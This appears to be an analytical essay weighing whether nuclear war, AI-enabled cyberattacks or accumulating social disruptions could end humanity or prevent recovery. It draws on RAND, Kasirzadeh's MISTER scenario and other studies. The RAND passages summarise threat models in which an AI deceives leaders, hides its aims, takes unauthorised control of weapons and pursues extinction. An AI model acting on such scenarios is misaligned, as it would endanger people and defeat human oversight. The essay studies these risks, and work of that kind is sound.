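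All this makes the death estimates for a small war very uncertain. It casts less doubt on a famine after a large war, because the Los Alamos and Livermore simulations covered only a hundred relatively small weapons. A large war would also destroy ports, refineries and fertiliser plants in countries that feed much of the world. According to the 2022 calculations, ending all food trade would leave about 5% of people without food even if harvests stayed normal, unless people ate some of the grain now fed to animals. Mass famine after a large war therefore seems likely even if the soot estimates are too high, though it might kill far fewer than five billion people.

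### Why RAND expects survivors

Even the largest war in the 2022 study leaves many people alive. The countries in its models had 6.7 billion people in 2010. Subtracting the 5.3 billion without food and the 360 million killed directly leaves about a billion, even if the two groups do not overlap. Australia and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, although they would probably receive many refugees.

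Unequal sharing of food raises the death toll in smaller wars, but it could prevent extinction in the largest. Most countries would then have too little food to keep everybody alive on equal rations, so equal sharing would kill nearly everyone there. People with farms, weapons or political power would probably keep more for themselves, and some of them would survive. That outcome would be awful, but it would contradict the fourth premise, which requires that humanity does not survive.

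Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They could not rule out extinction by disease, and considered extreme heating a real threat, though they were unsure how AI would help to cause it.

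In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer gives three reasons to doubt that a nuclear war could kill everyone. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is the weakest reason, because a smaller disaster might still kill everyone. The size and spread of the population is a stronger reason, and the famine estimates support it.

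The RAND researchers also considered how AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, including by deceiving leaders or taking control of weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as finding "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction. But according to a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, the full report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and stops short of calling them existential because the researchers think a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone.

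### What a human attacker would need

RAND researchers concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without humans to maintain it.

A person who uses AI to provoke a nuclear war needs less than RAND's AI would, because two governments do the killing. He has to deceive people, but perhaps only for the hours or days before the war begins, whereas RAND's AI would have to hide a much longer project. He needs no control over missiles if his forgery convinces a leader who controls them, though he would need some if he broke into a nuclear command network instead. He does not have to want extinction or survive the war.

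If the war leaves survivors, as RAND expects, someone would have to find and kill scattered communities on several continents to end humanity. Human attackers would have to want everyone dead, have weapons and transport that still worked, and avoid or overpower the people they were hunting. They would also have to find food and fuel in a ruined world, which might be harder for them than surviving would be for an AI that needed only electricity and robots. An apocalyptic cult might want to try this, but no known group has come close to being able to do it.

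In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND set the bar too high, because conquerors rarely have to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory says an AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and however slowly. One commenter answered that this changes the subject, since RAND had asked about ways of killing people. The Observatory replied that control makes killing everyone much easier.

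The Observatory is right about an AI that can rule, but its argument has little bearing on someone who provokes a war. A militant who deceives two governments into destroying each other does not gain command of the survivors. The Rotterdam example also depended on an army that could occupy the country, and the occupation lasted only five years. The argument applies better to a state that uses AI to gain permanent control over everyone else, which could be an existential catastrophe without killing most people. Nuclear war would be a poor way to gain such control, because it would destroy much of what the conqueror wanted to rule.

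### Whether the survivors would recover

Humanity could survive the war but still lose its long-term potential if the survivors never rebuilt. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but rebuilding a civilisation with science, industry and a decent life for most people would be harder.

There are good reasons to expect recovery. A billion survivors would be about as many people as lived on Earth around 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was under way, and they would have libraries, tools and enormous amounts of scrap metal. They would also know that antibiotics and electric motors are possible, and roughly how these work. The worst of the cold would pass within about a decade. Some countries might keep their governments and universities if they could feed themselves. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines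 which crops could feed New Zealand if all its trade stopped. Other researchers have looked for foods that need little sunlight, and in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* they design balanced diets for a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. They acknowledge that much depends on how far industry, energy supplies and trade survive.

Arguments that humanity might not recover from a nuclear war mostly concern further disasters. RAND's researchers warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agrees that nuclear war is not a major direct extinction risk, but thinks the post neglects lasting harm to civilisation. The commenter argues that a war could ruin international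 cooperation and release biological weapons just as defences against them failed. The commenter also thinks liberal democracy arose partly by luck and might not develop again.

The National Academies committee raises the possibility that the world could stay cold after the soot from a nuclear war had gone, because more ice and snow would reflect more sunlight. This could potentially bring on long-lasting ice age conditions. People lived through the last ice age as foragers, and farming developed only after it ended, so such a change might be the most direct obstacle to recovery. The committee gives no probability for it and notes that researchers have studied the ocean's response to nuclear war with only one model of the whole Earth system.

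Recovery seems more likely than not, although there is no precedent for the worldwide collapse of an industrial civilisation. Bostrom challenges pessimists to explain why people would never rebuild. It is hard to do so with famine alone, because famines end and survivors have children. The pessimists' better arguments depend on a second catastrophe, such as an engineered plague or a tyranny that nobody can remove. Nuclear war therefore looks more like a risk factor for existential catastrophe than a complete cause of it.

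### Larger arsenals in the future

These conclusions apply to the weapons that exist now. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, nearly six times as many as today, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. The forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* covers only present risks, a limit its writer conceded in a discussion with readers and agreed to make clear.

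Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, told The Debrief that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that plausibly might, through fallout and other effects. More warheads would not necessarily produce proportionally more cooling, since the National Academies committee notes that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. Fallout has no such limit, because each additional weapon designed to spread it could contaminate more land. A government would need a strange reason to build such an arsenal, perhaps a wish to make any attack on it suicidal. If one did, an attacker could cause far more harm with the same forged warning.

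### Cyberattack as a route to another danger

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling large problems, thinks AI-enabled cyberattacks are unlikely to pose an existential threat on their own. Any such threat would most likely come from an attack that worsens another existential risk, for example by triggering the release of nuclear weapons or helping a group obtain the information to build a biological weapon.

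The first part of this claim fits the evidence. People can usually repair what malicious code shuts down, as with the sabotaged power grid. Even if an attack disabled infrastructure everywhere for a year and killed enormous numbers of people, the disruption would not by itself be permanent.

The second part needs a qualification for nuclear weapons. If a war fought with present arsenals would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, a cyberattack that set off a full nuclear war would usually cause a global catastrophe, not an existential one. The biological route may be more direct, since RAND's researchers could not rule out extinction by engineered disease. But an attacker who stole information would still have to make the pathogen and spread it, including to people who had isolated themselves. The claim also covers only what a cyberattack does by itself or through one other danger,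 so it leaves open whether many smaller attacks could slowly cause a collapse.

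## Whether combined attacks could cause a collapse without recovery

A market crash can wipe out savings and a riot can kill people, but neither causes deaths on a global scale. The flash crash of 2010 mostly reversed within minutes, and the British riots of 2024 lasted about a week. Such events could still affect humanity's long-term future in two ways. They might act as risk factors for other catastrophes, for example by leaving governments too hostile to each other to cooperate against a pandemic. Or several of them together might cause a collapse that none could cause alone.

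It is much harder to argue that a collapse would be permanent if it involved no plague or nuclear war, because the survivors would still have most of their tools and knowledge.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a single large, abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources for a goal of its own. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening society's ability to absorb shocks, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. She compares this accumulation to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

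The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adopts the distinction and gives nuclear war as an example of decisive risk, since a few people control the weapons and could use them deliberately. She models accumulation on a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as reserves were large enough, a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules.

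The danger can grow unnoticed. Suppose, for example, that ten banks each hold $12 billion in reserve and one of them suddenly needs $50 billion. It can borrow what it lacks from the others, because together they hold $120 billion. Now suppose every bank cuts its reserve by $1 billion a year. For seven years the same shock would do no visible harm, because the combined reserves would never fall below $50 billion. In the eighth year they would fall to $40 billion, and an attacker who caused the shock could bring the bank down with no more skill than one who had failed seven years earlier.

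Each attack can also use up reserves of money, staff time and public trust that a society might need for the next one. This can happen even if the attackers don't cooperate or know of one another. A single attacker could instead hit the power grid, the banks and public debate on the same day, which would make the failures more likely to coincide. But the victims would probably see that as an act of war and unite against it, whereas a steady run of unconnected smaller attacks might not provoke a strong response.

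### The perfect storm MISTER

Kasirzadeh uses a thought experiment set in 2040 to illustrate how harms could accumulate. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

By 2040 in this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked huge numbers of household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Much of this is structural risk, such as job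 losses from automation that was not intended to do harm, but it gives malicious people more to exploit.

In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and cuts off electricity to billions of people. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People protest and riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Small errors in AI systems grow into large ones and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to respond together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse irreversibly.

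Kasirzadeh argues for some of these steps and only narrates others.

| Step | What supports it in her paper |
|---|---|
| Weakened trust and markets | Research on manipulation, surveillance and automated trading, though she stipulates the economic figures |
| Attack on grids on three continents | Narrated, apart from a general point that failures can spread through a grid |
| Financial collapse | A mechanism, since automated trading can amplify a shock, but no account of why trading halts and central banks fail |
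| Unrest fed by disinformation | Research on how false information divides people, but none on how much unrest would follow |
| Failed cooperation | Narrated |
| War | Narrated |
| No recovery | Asserted as a possibility |

A thought experiment need not prove every step, but the steps this one narrates without proof are very large, including a blackout affecting billions of people. Grids on different continents have few links to one another, so the attackers would probably need either many separate break-ins or a flaw in equipment that all the grids use. AI agents make the break-ins take less work. Still, the blackout that hackers caused in Ukraine in December 2015 was much smaller. It cut off about 230,000 customers, and staff restored the power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

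A blackout does not always lead to riots. When New York lost power in July 1977, there was looting and arson in several neighbourhoods, and the police arrested more than 3,000 people. But the city stayed mostly calm in August 2003, when a blackout hit some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Both blackouts were short. After two weeks without power, many cities would be running out of clean water, food and medicine, and the calm of 2003 is weak evidence of how people would behave then.

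The pathogens do not reappear in the final sequence. Their absence is odd, because an engineered disease could kill far more people than a blackout, and RAND's researchers could not rule out that one could cause extinction. Adding a pandemic would make the ending more plausible, but it would also change the argument. The disease would cause most of the deaths, and the distrust and disorder would be risk factors that made it harder to stop.

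### Past collapses and the problem of testing

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without leading to extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

Her reply shows that the damage could spread, which is the fourth of the five conditions, but not that it would be permanent. The pandemic reached nearly every country, but the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019. Countries also received vaccines, spare parts and advice through the same connections that spread the virus.

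A stronger version of her reply is that when a region collapsed in the past, people elsewhere kept its knowledge and could eventually trade with it or resettle it. If every region collapsed together, no outsiders would be left to help. The historical record is also biased, because anyone able to study it must live in a world that has not suffered a permanent global collapse. These are good reasons not to treat past recoveries as a guarantee, but they suggest that recovery might take much longer, not that it would never happen. People built the first cities without help from an outside civilisation or books explaining how to do it.

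The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions, so the hypothesis is of little use. Kasirzadeh answers that the hypothesis's complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex. She wants bodies that monitor separate sectors, share what they find and look for signs that a threshold is near, much as financial regulators do. She also calls for computer simulations.

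This reply is only partly convincing. Even if the hypothesis is a more realistic description, it is very hard to refute because it allows for any number of small causes over any length of time. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of the feedback involved, and that they do not know which early warnings to look for.

Parts of the hypothesis are easier to test. Vredenburgh points to the stress tests that central banks have used since the 2008 crisis, in which a supervisor works out whether a bank could still pay its debts after a specified shock. An electricity company could also test whether it can restart its network without the internet. These tests need something to measure, such as a bank's capital or a generator's fuel. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much distrust a society can bear before its government stops functioning.

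Vredenburgh also explains why people might fail to act on the results. A rule against serious risks may never apply if officials consider each new use of AI separately, because each adds very little danger and may bring large benefits. The same officials might object if they considered all the uses together. Security spending can go wrong in the same way. An attack that forces a hospital to cancel a week of appointments may not justify an expensive new system, even if fifty such attacks would.

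### How much depends on the links between steps

Multiplying small probabilities can make a scenario with many steps look negligible. If five independent steps each had a 10% chance of happening in a given decade, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of all five happening would be 1 in 100,000.

If the first step instead makes each of the other four 50% likely once it happens, and those four do not otherwise affect one another, the chance of all five is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 160. The sequence is then 625 times more likely than before, although the chance of the first step is still 10%.

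Links between the steps may not change the average amount of trouble. If the other four steps are each about 5.6% likely in decades without the first, each still happens in 10% of decades overall, so counting only how often each step occurred would show no difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that the expected losses of separate parts can be added up whether or not the parts are linked, but that links change the chance of severe losses happening together.

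Failures that spread differ from failures with a common cause. If a blackout stops card payments, the failure has spread from the grid to the banks, and generators at the banks would help. Generators would be useless if the grid and the banks both failed because they used the same flawed software. Defences can also share a weakness, as the routes that carry a nuclear launch order might.

Links between the steps can also make a collapse less likely. If the first step frightens governments into cooperating, so that each of the other four becomes 2% likely, the chance of all five is about 1 in 60 million. All three figures are hypothetical, but they show that the answer depends enormously on how the steps affect one another, which nobody has measured.

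Jedlička (2026), *Why do we need social singularity?*, challenges this assumption on sociological grounds. He objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse. In it, people slide towards catastrophe without organising, changing their minds or fighting back, which he finds implausible given how societies have responded to earlier technologies. He overstates this a little, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions feedback that contains a crisis. But he is right that MISTER gives such responses almost no part. It includes no repair crews, emergency loans or voters who throw out a failing government.

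Opposition would not necessarily make the world safer. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, and thinks that expecting very advanced systems could cause upheaval before they arrive. He gives a bank run as an example of a self-fulfilling belief, and a malicious person might well try to start one. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt a steady decline into ruin, but not a good reason to assume that people's reactions would stop such a decline.

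### Attacks as risk factors

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues more modestly that existing AI could worsen recognised dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. For instance, social media algorithms that reward anger can make voters more divided, and a divided parliament may fail to pass a law to prepare the country for a pandemic. If people then distrust the health authorities, fewer will accept vaccines. In both cases, AI makes the pandemic harder to stop but does not cause it.

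Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these connections as a diagram and think AI's effect on relations between states may be especially important because it affects most of the dangers. They give cybersecurity a surprisingly small role, expecting cyberattacks to raise existential risk only by changing relations between states. In MISTER, a cyberattack sets off the collapse directly. The evidence on attacks so far fits Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's view better. An intrusion that makes two nuclear powers more suspicious could contribute to a war even if it does little damage itself.

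They acknowledge that conclusions from the diagram are speculative, since counting arrows does not measure how strong each effect is. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits, such as faster vaccine design, so they cannot say whether AI raises the total risk. Financial markets are not in the diagram, but a crash could have a similar effect by using up money and attention.

A risk factor can matter only as much as the danger it worsens. If, to use invented figures again, a pandemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation for good and a campaign of lies doubled that chance, the campaign would add 1 in 10,000. The lies could be a major cause of death in an ordinary pandemic and still add very little existential risk.

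### Scenarios of decay

Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes "decay" scenarios, in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without one obvious war or takeover. He scores each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity, where a severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
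| Misaligned Metrics | Unreliable AI spreads into every part of life | 7 | 2 |
| Monolithic Monopoly | One AI company escapes effective control | 6 | 3 |
| Cascading Collapse | A computer virus cripples an automated economy | 4 | 4 |
| Heaven on Earth | People become addicted to virtual lives | 3 | 4 |
| Hell on Earth | Ideologies that glorify suffering spread | 2 | 8 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |

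Cascading Collapse is the closest to MISTER. Hackers working for a rogue state attack an enemy's financial system with a virus that rewrites itself to escape detection. Much of the system runs the same software, and the virus also finds a flaw in a widely used chip. Within days, tens of millions of people around the world lose access to their money and records. Bank runs, riots and political crises follow.

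Martin's scenario ends quite differently from Kasirzadeh's. Experts slowly rebuild the damaged systems, and people feel the effects for decades. He thinks millions could die, which he compares to a major war without nuclear weapons, but considers extinction very unlikely. The two scenarios begin in much the same way, and neither author derives the ending from evidence about how societies recover. Readers who find one ending more believable are mostly relying on how resilient they think people are.

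Martin concludes that there is "no obvious path to existential catastrophe" from decay scenarios in general, but he makes an exception for the spread of weapons. In 21st Century Visigoths, terrorists use AI to develop a virus that kills more than half of humanity. The knowledge needed to make such weapons remains widely available afterwards, so any society that rebuilds could be attacked again, which might prevent recovery. Martin doubts the premises because governments would probably try hard to control such weapons, defenders would have AI too, and most attackers do not want to kill everyone.

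He says that his scores rest on intuition, so they cannot replace evidence. They also cannot be probabilities, because a 40% chance of existential catastrophe would not fit what he writes about Cascading Collapse. They are more useful as a ranking. Of the social breakdowns that involve no new weapons, the three that sound most severe either score low for severity or seem unlikely to happen.

### What followed earlier crashes

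The link between financial collapse and political trouble has better evidence than any other in the chain. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) examined 827 general elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014. They tracked politics for up to ten years after the start of each recession that came with a banking crisis, and compared the results with those for ordinary recessions and for severe slumps in which the banks survived.

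In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% to about 13%. The far left did not gain as much. Governments' majorities shrank and parliaments split into more parties, which probably made it harder to deal with the crisis. The effects were much weaker after other kinds of slump, perhaps because voters blame a banking crisis on bad policy and resent paying to rescue the banks.

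*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a shorter account of the research, also reports that violent riots doubled and anti-government demonstrations almost tripled in the five years after a crisis, compared with the five years before. But a clash involving little more than 100 people could count as a riot, so a doubling would not necessarily bring a country close to collapse.

The study covers only banking crises and excludes crashes confined to the stock market, so it provides no evidence that pushing share prices down for twenty minutes would strengthen extremists. An attacker would first have to bring down important banks, or strike when they were already close to failing.

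Germany in the Depression is the most frightening case. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932, a year after a severe German banking crisis. Hitler became chancellor six months later, and his government started a world war. So a financial collapse can contribute to extremism and extremism to war, as in MISTER. But the Depression also hit the United States, Britain and Sweden, which all remained democracies. Unlike them, Germany had lost a war, and many German conservative politicians were willing to help Hitler into power.

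During the 2008 financial crisis, banks failed in several countries and far-right parties gained support, including Golden Dawn in Greece. But central banks lent to one another, governments rescued banks, and no war between major powers followed. International cooperation, which fails in MISTER, became closer during the worst months. This is evidence against the idea that a crash must lead to a breakdown between states, though an attacker might choose a time when governments were less willing to help each other.

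Funke and colleagues found that most of the political effects faded within a decade, and only the larger number of parties in parliament seemed to last. This is reassuring, but their data end in 2014, too early to show how long the effects of 2008 lasted. Far-right parties in several European countries have grown since then, partly for other reasons. The study's measures of government support and parliamentary division also leave out elections held under the German, Italian and Portuguese dictatorships. Such elections mean little, but leaving them out removes some of the cases in which politics did not return to normal. The Portuguese dictatorship, which began before the Depression, lasted until 1974.

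### Recovery, and what could prevent it

Societies have recovered from much worse than a crash. West Germany and Japan lost millions of people and many of their cities in the Second World War, and within about fifteen years both were prosperous democracies. Rwanda's economy was back to its earlier size by about 2000, six years after the genocide, though under a government that tolerates little opposition. All three had outside help. Recovery can take a long time even when the rest of the world is intact. Somalia's central government fell in 1991 and had no permanent replacement until 2012.

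Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring that a society cannot recover because it has not yet done so. An observer in 2005, for example, might have concluded that the Somali state would never return. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent therefore has to identify what prevents every realistic route to recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that recovery from past disasters does not guarantee recovery from the next one.

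The most promising explanation for why a society might not recover is that it could lose the means of repair. To restart a grid, engineers need telephones, fuel, spare transformers and a way to get paid, and most of these depend on electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society may keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to organise them. If people had also relied on AI for so long that few knew how to run a power station or a payment system without it, a collapse could last for many years.

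Humanity could still recover from a collapse that lasted for years. Hundreds of millions of people live mainly by small-scale farming, and many of them could feed themselves without banks or a national grid. Manuals, machines and trained people would survive in thousands of places. For the collapse to be permanent, every one of those places would have to fail to rebuild for as long as people existed, and lost savings and distrust don't explain why that would happen.

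A lasting tyranny might prevent recovery. Frightened people could accept a ruler who promised order, and AI surveillance could help that ruler stay in power. Past dictatorships have ended through war, revolt, economic failure or quarrels over succession, often with pressure from abroad. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and perhaps no organised opposition at home. However, Martin rates his totalitarian scenarios as fairly implausible and finds no good evidence that AI would favour dictatorship strongly enough to produce them. A general collapse would also make such a regime harder to build, because a ruler would need working power grids and communications to watch the whole world.
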